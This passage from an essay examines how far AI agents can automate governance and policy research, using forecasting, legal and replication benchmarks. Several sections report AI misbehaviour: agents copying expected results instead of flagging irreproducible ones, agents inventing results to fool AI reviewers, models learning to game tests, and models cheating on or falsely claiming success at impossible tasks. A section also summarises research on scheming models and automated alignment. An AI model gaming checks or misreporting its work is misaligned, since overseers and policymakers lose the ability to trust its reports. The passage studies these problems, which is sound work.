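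A professional can be skilled at one task and poor at another that looks closely related. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices but do much less well with indications of fraud. This is weak evidence, since their source was a personal communication from another researcher. But if AI auditors are similar, they might judge reliably whether a company held the safety meetings it promised and less reliably whether its staff were hiding something. An AI system that learned from these auditors' reports would have the same strength and weakness.

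An AI system might still do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with simple mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and neither did better in 65. Rules have an advantage when clues are weak because they apply the clues the same way every time. Banks have largely replaced loan officers with such rules for this reason.

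A bank can build a statistical formula to predict repayment because it has thousands of similar loans and knows which borrowers repaid. Kahneman and Klein list a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and stable conditions among the requirements for such a formula, and AI policy is short of all three. Language models can reason about a case unlike any in the record, so they may need these things less than a formula does, but it would still be hard to tell whether their reasoning was sound.

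"Zero validity" is probably too strong for political events in the near future. After the original study, Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, that identified "superforecasters" who consistently beat others on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Those questions also give forecasters much better feedback, which is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's account. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he connected the tournament project with the decision to return to his earlier results.

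Political experts also have little reason to seek such feedback. Tetlock and Gardner point out that a famous pundit who enters a forecasting tournament against ordinary people can at best meet expectations, and has a good chance of losing. As a result, much of the political judgement an AI system could learn from has no record of how often it was right.

### A check that arrives late

Some questions that matter for policy get a clear answer, but only after people have had to act. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

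| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
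| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

Except for the mathematics result, whose formal validation could take several years, these forecasts named a date and an observable outcome, so scoring them takes almost no judgement. Even so, Todd needed most of a year to learn from his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors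 by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

A model in training can receive more feedback in an hour than Todd received in that year. Anyone who drafted AI legislation in 2025 had to rely on forecasts that nobody could yet score. By the time the scores came in, the AI systems the legislation covered had changed.

How accurate forecasters seem depends on which forecasters and questions are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey and found the median forecast mostly about right. On FrontierMath, those forecasters predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and the result was 40.7%, much closer than Todd's prediction of 32% for a year later. Their clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. They also predicted 60% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. The article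 first gave the actual result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the size of the miss, so even a benchmark score can be uncertain after the deadline.

Forecasters got at least one social question right. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

Scoring a forecast also doesn't score a strategy based on it. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Whether or not it arrives by then, that one outcome can't show whether the chance was significant. It will show even less about whether people who changed careers or wrote laws in response made the best choice.

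### Expensive checks and unknown checks

Some questions are hard to check because finding the answer takes a lot of work, and others because nobody knows what would count as finding it. Barnard and Robertson's question about how much NIST standards reduce accident rates is of the first kind. Researchers could answer it with enough accident records, or with a large experiment in which only some companies adopted a standard. The question of what rights digital beings should have is of the second kind, because no experiment would show which answer is right.

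Money can solve the first problem. If an expert review of a policy memo cost $5,000, a company could buy a thousand reviews for $5 million and train a model on them. AI agents could also make some checks cheaper by collecting records or reading documents. Some researchers therefore expect AI to take over tasks with expensive checks much sooner than other tasks that are hard to check. If they're right, AI might automate a good part of governance research only a few years after machine learning research. But when nobody knows how to check the answers to a question, spending more on it might only produce more opinions.

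Some strategy work can also become easier to evaluate with time. A memo that nobody can evaluate today may be fairly easy to evaluate in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. But two years may not be enough to show whether a research agenda for making AI safe was a good one, and experts who disagreed about it at the start may still disagree.

People can also misjudge whether a task can be checked. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models got so little right that a grader would have found nothing to give marks for, and people might have concluded that nobody could check the task. Later models made steady progress. Some policy tasks may also look uncheckable today because models do so poorly on them. However, the experiment covered only one task, and reproducing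 research has a known target, unlike the question of digital rights.

Vague terms also make some strategy questions hard to check. In an online discussion, a critic of current strategy research considered whether future values will be "locked in", meaning that nobody could change them any more. The critic expected an odd borderline case in which neither "yes" nor "no" would be a sensible answer. Even "extinction" becomes unclear if people have uploaded their minds to computers or altered their own biology beyond recognition. A defender of strategy research replied that the usual stories about AI disaster end with everyone literally dead, which needs no new definition. Both can be right about different questions. When a question's terms are unclear, researchers would have to settle what they mean before anyone, human or AI, could check an answer.

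### Is politics chaotic or poorly understood?

The same two people disagreed about why it is hard to tell whether past work on AI safety and governance did good or harm. The critic worried that the safety movement had sped up AI development, and that governance work had turned the US administration against AI safety. The defender suspected that such effects are uncertain mainly because social and political processes are chaotic. If so, strategy research alone wouldn't remove the uncertainty, and researchers might need to simulate large numbers of societies to see which events tend to lead to which outcomes.

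The critic answered that everything looks chaotic until someone understands it, as the motion of the planets did before Kepler found his laws. On this view, researchers lack good concepts, and good concepts would also make simulations easier to build. The defender replied that some things really are chaotic, and both accepted that nobody knows how much of politics is chaotic.

Suppose the defender is right. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecaster's information keep growing. If an error doubles every month, making that information 1,000 times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only about ten months, because 2^10 is 1,024. Even a far more intelligent AI system could therefore forecast only a little further ahead. It could still estimate how often different outcomes occur, as weather services do by running many simulations, and it could help governments notice trouble and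 respond quickly. But it couldn't tell a legislature how an audit law passed this year will have affected the industry by 2040.

If the critic is right, AI systems might one day develop a theory of politics good enough to test laws in simulation. Researchers could then try thousands of versions of an audit law, and much of governance research would become as easy to automate as machine learning. But a person or an AI system would first have to invent the theory, and there is no quick and easy way to check that work. Kepler's example is only partly encouraging, because planets return along the same paths and he had years of careful observations to compare with his predictions. Political theorists have few similar cases to work from, and in each of them people react to what others predict.

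How much forecasting can improve may vary by question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* compares sports results, where much of the uncertainty is chance, with a question that depends on how near artificial general intelligence is and whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or complement them. A sufficiently intelligent forecaster might know almost everything there is to know about the second question. An AI system could therefore be good at predicting when a technology will arrive but bad at predicting which government will be in power at the time.

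Longer-range forecasts could help show whether politics is chaotic or only poorly understood. If it is chaotic, better forecasters should lose most of their advantage as questions reach further ahead, however intelligent they are. If it is only poorly understood, the best AI systems should keep improving on distant questions too. Few such results exist yet. ForecastBench compares AI and human forecasters, but the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones with plenty of data, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts. The longer-range questions that depend more on judgement have not yet been resolved.

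## The reply that governance questions contain many checkable parts

A legislator deciding how to vote on a state audit law needs answers to many smaller questions, most of which can be checked. An aide can look up existing law, and an economist can find out what audits cost in other industries. Nobody can test the law itself the way a laboratory tests a training recipe, and nobody can check the final recommendation. But if AI agents could answer the smaller questions quickly and well, they might still do most of the work of governance research.

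### Ten parts of the audit question

The cost of checking a legal answer in this table comes from a legal benchmark, and the time to redo a study comes from a test that used one published paper. The other figures are rough estimates.

| Part of the question | Check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| What do state and federal laws already require? | Text of statutes and court decisions | About four lawyer-hours per question |
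| How many companies would the law cover? | Data on revenue and training runs | Days, or longer if companies keep the figures private |
| What do audits cost in other industries? | Published fees | Days |
| How often have auditors there found serious faults? | Audit reports and inspection records | Weeks |
| Did accidents or fraud fall after audits became compulsory? | Redoing published studies | Under an hour of an agent's time per study if data and code are public |
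| Which of a developer's safety claims can an auditor test? | Experiment: plant known faults in a model and see which ones auditors find | Weeks, plus computing |
| How much access does an auditor need? | Experiment: give several teams different access to the same model | Weeks, plus the teams' pay |
| Are there enough qualified auditors? | Survey of audit firms and testing laboratories | Weeks |
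| What will companies probably do in response? | Later events | A year or more |
| Would the law survive a challenge in court? | A later ruling | Years |

Agents could work on the first eight parts at the same time and might finish within weeks. They could offer only forecasts for the last two until the events happen. The audit question as a whole has almost none of the properties that make a task easy to train on, but the legal part has several. Lawyers largely agree on which answers are right, and a grader can mark many attempts at once.

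### Legal and documentary research

For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 practising attorneys write 413 questions about US law, each with a model answer, a list of sources and a checklist of what a correct answer must contain. At least one other attorney reviewed each question. Each question took about four attorney-hours, so the whole set took around 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year.

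An agent has three hours per question and can search the web and a database of court opinions. Its answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every item on the checklist, about nine on average, and cites only real sources. The best of the 13 models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right. With partial credit it earned 85.4% of the marks, so many of its failures were nearly complete answers. Without search tools it got only 8.7% fully right, which suggests that it relied on looking up the law rather than on memory.

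Scores have since risen. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) page with 55.8%. It took about $9 and 52 minutes per question. Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored only half a percentage point less and took 59 cents and five minutes per question.

Models do relatively well on questions about how regulations work together, which resemble parts of the audit question. They averaged 37.8% on these, compared with 28.4% overall. But they averaged only 20.7% when they had to reconcile several authorities, such as the laws of different states or conflicting court decisions. Answering the audit question takes both skills, because the Illinois law overlaps with those of California and New York.

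Even checks on legal answers are imperfect. Two attorneys marking the same checklist item agreed 83.4% of the time. Marks from GPT-5.4, which grades the benchmark, matched the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time.

The text of the law can be a better check than an expert's summary of it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports a test of STARA, an AI system that surveyed unemployment law in all 50 states. Its accuracy was 83% when researchers compared its answers with a reference list compiled by experts at a federal agency. The researchers then looked up provisions that STARA had reported but the list lacked, and found many of them in the state codes. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

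Any research report can be checked for whether its cited sources support its claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which the share of citations that supported the claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a later test on 100 tasks, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Both tests date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may do better. An agent can also find many citation errors by reopening each source before it submits the report.

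### Redoing policy evaluations

Researchers need policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's effects from data, to learn whether audits reduced accidents elsewhere. Agents can start by redoing published studies and checking their results against the published numbers.

*REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could assess the reproducibility of social science papers. The best existing agent scored 21.4%, and an improved one scored 36.6%. Less than a year later, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers.

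Part of this improvement comes from the choice of tasks. Except for ten tasks with missing materials, Alizadeh and colleagues used only results they had already reproduced three times by running the code themselves. The scores therefore measure how well agents reproduce sound work, not how well they handle the literature as a whole.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by withholding the code. Their agents got the original data and a description of the methods for 48 economics and political science papers, and had to write the analysis from scratch. The three best agents found an effect in the same direction as the original more than 85% of the time, and over 70% of their estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. Most errors arose because the papers left out details of their methods.

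Agents can also update old studies. In January 2026, the political economist Andy Hall had Claude Code redo and extend a study of universal voting by mail that he had co-written. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports Straus's independent audit of the work. In under an hour, Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly and collected new data with few mistakes. It correctly dated a change in voting rules for 29 of 30 California counties, and Straus had at first made the same mistake about the remaining county. But Claude made much more serious errors when it added its own analyses beyond the original design.

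Other evidence is less favourable. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI working autonomously reproduced 37% of results. People with AI help did no better than people without it and found fewer major errors. The teams used general-purpose language models, so the findings may be a poor guide to the newest coding agents.

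Knowing the expected answer can also mislead an agent. When Alizadeh and colleagues included the published paper with the data and code, Claude Code's overall score rose slightly. But on the ten tasks whose results nobody could reproduce with the available materials, its accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, because agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting the problem. Small changes in the instructions could lead agents to search for an analysis that gave the expected result. An official who asks an agent to show that audits work might get an analysis chosen for that conclusion, and would have no published number to check it against.

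### Technical governance

In some areas of governance, researchers can check much of the work from start to finish. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It lists six capacities: assessing AI systems, giving outsiders access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning principles into technical standards, and monitoring the industry.

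Researchers can study many of these problems by experiment. For example, policymakers are interested in watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods achieve what policymakers want. Researchers can add a watermark to a thousand images, try to remove it, and count how many a detector still recognises. They can also test whether a model resists malicious changes by inviting skilled people to attempt them.

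Reuel and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could audit models more thoroughly if researchers had reliable ways to evaluate a model from its answers alone. An agent could develop such a method, test it on models with planted faults, and revise it until it found more of them. This is hill-climbing, so agents that speed up machine-learning research should speed it up too.

The same experiments can't settle what governments should do with the tools. Special chips might reveal that someone is secretly developing a dangerous model, but a government could also use them to spy on people doing legitimate work. Engineers can measure how accurately the chips report what they are running, but not how much surveillance is acceptable. Reuel and colleagues add that some goals conflict, since giving outsiders more access to a model can make it harder to secure. They write that solving every problem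 on their list wouldn't solve AI governance, and that many problems may need mainly non-technical solutions.

### Choosing and weighing the parts

Someone has to choose which smaller questions to ask, and correct answers won't show whether the choice was good. For example, an agent could answer all ten questions in the table correctly and never consider whether a company could use a clean audit report to defend itself if sued over an accident. That defence might affect companies' behaviour more than the auditors' fees do.

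Claude made a mistake of this kind in the study of voting by mail. It used the dates when California counties adopted the Voter's Choice Act, because in the original study those dates determined which counties sent every voter a ballot. But California sent ballots to all its voters in 2020 and later made this permanent. From 2020 on, every county in the three states in the study had universal voting by mail, so in the new years there were no counties without it to compare against.

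Straus noticed the problem. Using Claude's definition and his own data, he estimated that voting by mail raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.4 percentage points, close to Claude's 0.3. When he counted every California county from 2020, the estimate rose to 0.9. The margins of error overlap, so the true effect may not differ much. But checking Claude's county dates one by one would not have revealed that they no longer measured the right thing.

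Agents also seem to be worse at choosing questions than at answering them. In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, agents choose a policy question, collect public data, analyse it and write a paper. An AI judge then compares pairs of papers, including some human-written ones from two leading economics journals. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that the human papers win 82.9% of their comparisons with AI papers.

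Li used other AI models to rate the ideas and the execution separately in 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. Li attributes 71% of the total gap to ideas, which matches their share of the two differences:

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71

About 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy, compared with only 24% of the human papers. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) found that the AI papers did better when many economists had already published on similar subjects. It found no such pattern among the human papers, but there were only 41 of them. If agents depend on existing work in this way, they may be weaker on audits of AI developers, which are new.

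These comparisons are unfair to AI in some ways. Journal editors had already selected the human papers, while the AI papers had not been selected. The models that rated the ideas were trained on the prestige of the journals that published past papers, so their ratings may partly reflect what top journals tend to publish. The judge in the contests was also an AI model and may have its own biases. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, though the narrow choice of methods is easier to see.

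Even after choosing the right questions, somebody has to weigh the answers. Drozdov and colleagues could grade legal research because attorneys had listed everything a correct answer needed. The team excluded work that involved strategy or judgement under uncertainty because it had no single correct answer. Supporters and opponents would probably disagree about what belonged on such a list for the whole audit question.

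### When measurable questions crowd out others

If agents make checkable questions easy to answer, researchers and officials may spend more time on those and less on questions that matter more. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI oversight. When people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975.

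Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. An AI developer could deliberately do something similar, but a model can also learn to do well on tests without anyone intending it, because developers train models to raise their scores.

They also cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that pre-release evaluations had become increasingly sophisticated while post-release monitoring remained underdeveloped. Most resources still go to testing before release, even though what matters is how systems behave in use. This is evidence that easier measurements can attract more effort, but companies and regulators also have good reason to test a system before its release.

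Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that limit one another rather than one combined score. They also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. An audit law could include both rules. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a measure had stopped working, and whether the law needed to measure something else.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that when AI systems write papers and other AI systems review them, papers that suit the reviewers may crowd out exploration. In one experiment it cites, designed to fool AI reviewers, agents invented results without doing any research, and the reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. Ordinary papers may cause less trouble. But a company that trained agents to write policy memos that an AI grader scored highly could end up with well-presented answers to unimportant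 questions.

### Errors that people fail to notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what could happen when agents do research that people can't reliably check. They focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Some researchers hope that each generation of AI agents will help make the next one safe.

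Under this plan, agents and people would combine their research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. A scheming model strategically pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing but disastrously wrong even if none of the research agents were scheming.

Their main concern is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy question that people can answer well, but they have a worse record of judging scientific theories. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they lacked evidence for it.

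Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected that mistake. Alignment researchers might not get the chance, because a developer that trusted a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous AI system before anyone discovered the error. For policymakers, this problem is most serious for decisions they can't easily reverse.

Bowkis and colleagues emphasise two difficult tasks that also occur in policy research. The first is interpreting indirect measurements. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they test its honesty or study weaker models. Similarly, auditors can count how often a company breaks its own safety rules, but someone has to judge what that number implies about catastrophic risk. The second task is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

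People make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors could be harder to spot, and most of them apply to policy:

- Developers train models on human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. A model that learned from officials' ratings of its memos would have the same weakness.
- AI systems make mistakes that people rarely would, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to another model that it is being tested. Strange mistakes could also occur in policy research, though a short memo is easier to read closely than a large body of code.
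- Agents often share the same underlying model, training data and methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide. Policy analysts who rely on the same agent would also tend to repeat its errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have trouble seeing how the results depend on one another. A legislative aide with a week to read 200 memos would face this problem too.
- Solutions for superhuman AI may rest on arguments that people can't understand. This matters less for most laws, because legislators must defend them and courts must interpret them. But a government might still act on an AI forecast that nobody could explain.

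The behaviour of current models makes some of these errors plausible. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its answers. People can catch such behaviour when they know that a task is impossible, but it would be harder to catch a model that falsely claimed in a policy memo to have weighed all the evidence.

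Breaking a large question into smaller ones may help, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. In alignment, a reviewer might have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another. In the audit question, agents can collect the history of financial audits, but someone has to decide how much it applies to AI developers, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how far this is true of alignment research, and the same uncertainty applies to policy.

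### Ten reports that agree

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each find evidence that a model is safe. If all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, their combined evidence is much weaker than it seems.

The same problem could mislead a legislator. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that audits reduce risk. Ten agents then each write a report that has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion, whether or not audits reduce risk. All ten conclude that they do.

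If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. Together they give odds of:

(7/3)^10 ≈ 4,784 to 1

The probability that audits reduce risk is then about 99.98%. But if all ten reports share one source of error, so that they are all correct or all wrong, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the probability is only 70%.

The legislator may not know whether the reports are independent. Even a small chance that they share one source of error makes a large difference:

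| Chance, before she reads them, that all ten share one source of error | Probability that audits reduce risk after all ten agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 100% | 70% |

The probability falls so quickly because ten independent reports of this quality would rarely agree. Even when audits reduce risk, all ten would be correct only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10 = 0.028), so complete agreement is a reason to suspect that the reports share a source.

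Checking the facts in each report might not reveal an assumption they all share. All ten could quote the law correctly and use accurate data, yet assume that companies will show auditors everything important. The legislator could have less to compare if she asked an agent to select the few best reports, but then she would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from safety engineering for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, although people can map only the connections they know about.

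It can also help to keep some of the research independent of the agents' reports. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* considers how a journal editor should use an AI assessment of a manuscript. If both reviewers see it, they may repeat its mistakes and miss the same problems, so the editor may learn more by giving it to only one of them. A legislative committee could likewise have one analyst start from the agents' reports and another start from the laws and the original data, without seeing the reports.

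## How well AI systems forecast events and judge strategies

An agent assessing an audit law has to forecast how companies will respond and whether the law will survive in court, but people can score those forecasts later. Forecasting tests therefore measure something closer to the judgement policy work needs than most benchmarks do.

### Brier scores and pastcasting

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the courts will uphold the audit law:

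- They uphold it: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- They strike it down: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16, so even well-calibrated forecasts score worse than a perfect 0 when they are uncertain. Harder questions produce worse scores, so scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

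New forecasts can take months or years to score, so developers also use pastcasting. They ask a model about events already decided and give it only information from before the outcome. The main hazard is that the model has access to later information. The events have to be later than its training data, which could otherwise include the outcomes. The model could also find the outcome while searching the web. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, warns that limiting a search engine to earlier dates isn't enough, because publishers update old articles and the choice of results can hint at the outcome. The company instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages when it writes each question, and its agents can search only those.

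Even rare leaks could account for a narrow AI lead in a pastcasting test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a test in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. The system's developers found possible leaks in 1.65% of search results. A leak that moves a forecast from 50% to certainty improves the score on that question by 0.25, so such leaks on only about one question in 80 would produce the whole difference.

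### Scores on past events

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes FutureSearch's second pastcasting benchmark, BTF-2. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. About a third concern regulation and public policy, and others cover court cases, diplomacy and markets. A third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026, including 371 with numerical answers, which FutureSearch scores with an extension of the Brier score.

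| Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | The company's own system | 0.119 |
| BTF-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| BTF-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| BTF-2 | GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| BTF-2 | Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 |
| BTF-3 | The company's own system | 0.116 |
| BTF-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 |
| BTF-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 |
| BTF-3 | GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.135 |

The company's system combines forecasts from several agents. The company sells forecasts, so it has an interest in these results, and it wrote the benchmarks on which it ranked its own system first. It had no human forecasters answer the questions, so the scores can't show whether AI forecasts better than people.

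They do show that the models know something useful. Liptay and colleagues split each score into calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and refinement (how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.005 to poor calibration and gained 0.073 from refinement. Someone who knew only what share of the questions ended in "yes", and gave that figure every time, would therefore have scored about:

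0.131 − 0.005 + 0.073 = 0.199

Much of Claude's lead over the other models came from finding evidence rather than weighing it. When all four models had to use the same prepared summaries and couldn't search, Claude's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, behind Gemini's 0.141.

Leaked outcomes were a bigger worry on BTF-3, because Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, about when FutureSearch wrote the questions. The company asked the model about five events from that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got all five wrong. The model's lead over others also wasn't concentrated on the questions that resolved soonest. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes but couldn't rule out that more recent knowledge of the news helped the model search.

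### Misreading leaders and institutions

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst BTF-2 forecasts. They chose some for their bad scores and others because the company's stronger system had done much better, which reduced the risk of blaming the model for surprising outcomes. They judged most of the forecasts to be high quality but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The model tended to misjudge what political and business leaders stood to gain and whether they would do what they said.

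In one question, Claude had to forecast whether Nigeria's university lecturers would start a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, which had begun two days too early to count. The union's president had said that the next phase would be total, with "no going back", but also that the union would meet again before deciding. Claude put the chance of a new strike at 72%. It had read both statements but left the second out of its final reasoning.

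The company's stronger system gave a probability of 30%. It took account of progress on five of the union's seven demands, the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace after a warning strike, and the Christmas holidays. The union suspended its strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December.

Claude made the opposite mistake about a Brazilian bill to promote the reuse of materials. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill in 2025 without holding one, and Claude gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure but none about why the government might want the bill passed soon. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Claude found information about the summit but raised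 its forecast only to 35%, compared with the stronger system's 70%.

The audit law would raise similar questions. A company that threatens to leave Illinois over it might mean it or be bargaining, and a stalled amendment might suddenly pass after an accident.

The stronger system more often emphasized how its own forecast might turn out wrong, which was among the three most prominent themes in 38% of its explanations, compared with about 10% of Claude's. Another model rated the explanations, and the more structured format of the stronger system's explanations may have affected the ratings.

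The experts reviewed only bad forecasts, so they would have missed cases where the model was right for the wrong reasons. Nobody measured how often skilled people make the same mistakes. The newer Claude Opus 5 may avoid some of these mistakes, since most of its largest wins on BTF-3 came from correctly doubting that something would happen before a deadline. But a forecaster who learned only to doubt deadlines would still have missed the Brazilian vote.

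### Comparisons with skilled people

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with people's. It draws some questions from prediction markets and similar platforms and generates the rest from data series, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, well behind the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

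The gap seems to have closed sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the scores of several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are arguably a better test of judgement than questions about data series. In mid-November, FutureSearch listed a different leader, with 69.5 points on a scale where an uninformed forecast scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. FutureSearch's own best entry had 67.6.

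The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses statistics to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but the institute also warns that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

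Doing well on the market questions may also take less judgement than it seems, because forecasters are given the market price and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. Matching the superforecasters on these questions could therefore take little more than knowing when to copy the market price.

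In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

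Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so only the best bots are close to skilled people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest on August 20. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. The best AI systems now seem about level with skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

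### Ranking new ventures

Business strategy resembles policy work in some ways, but researchers can score some strategic judgments sooner. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects were still raising money, so neither group could look up the answer. The researchers published the predictions before the results came in.

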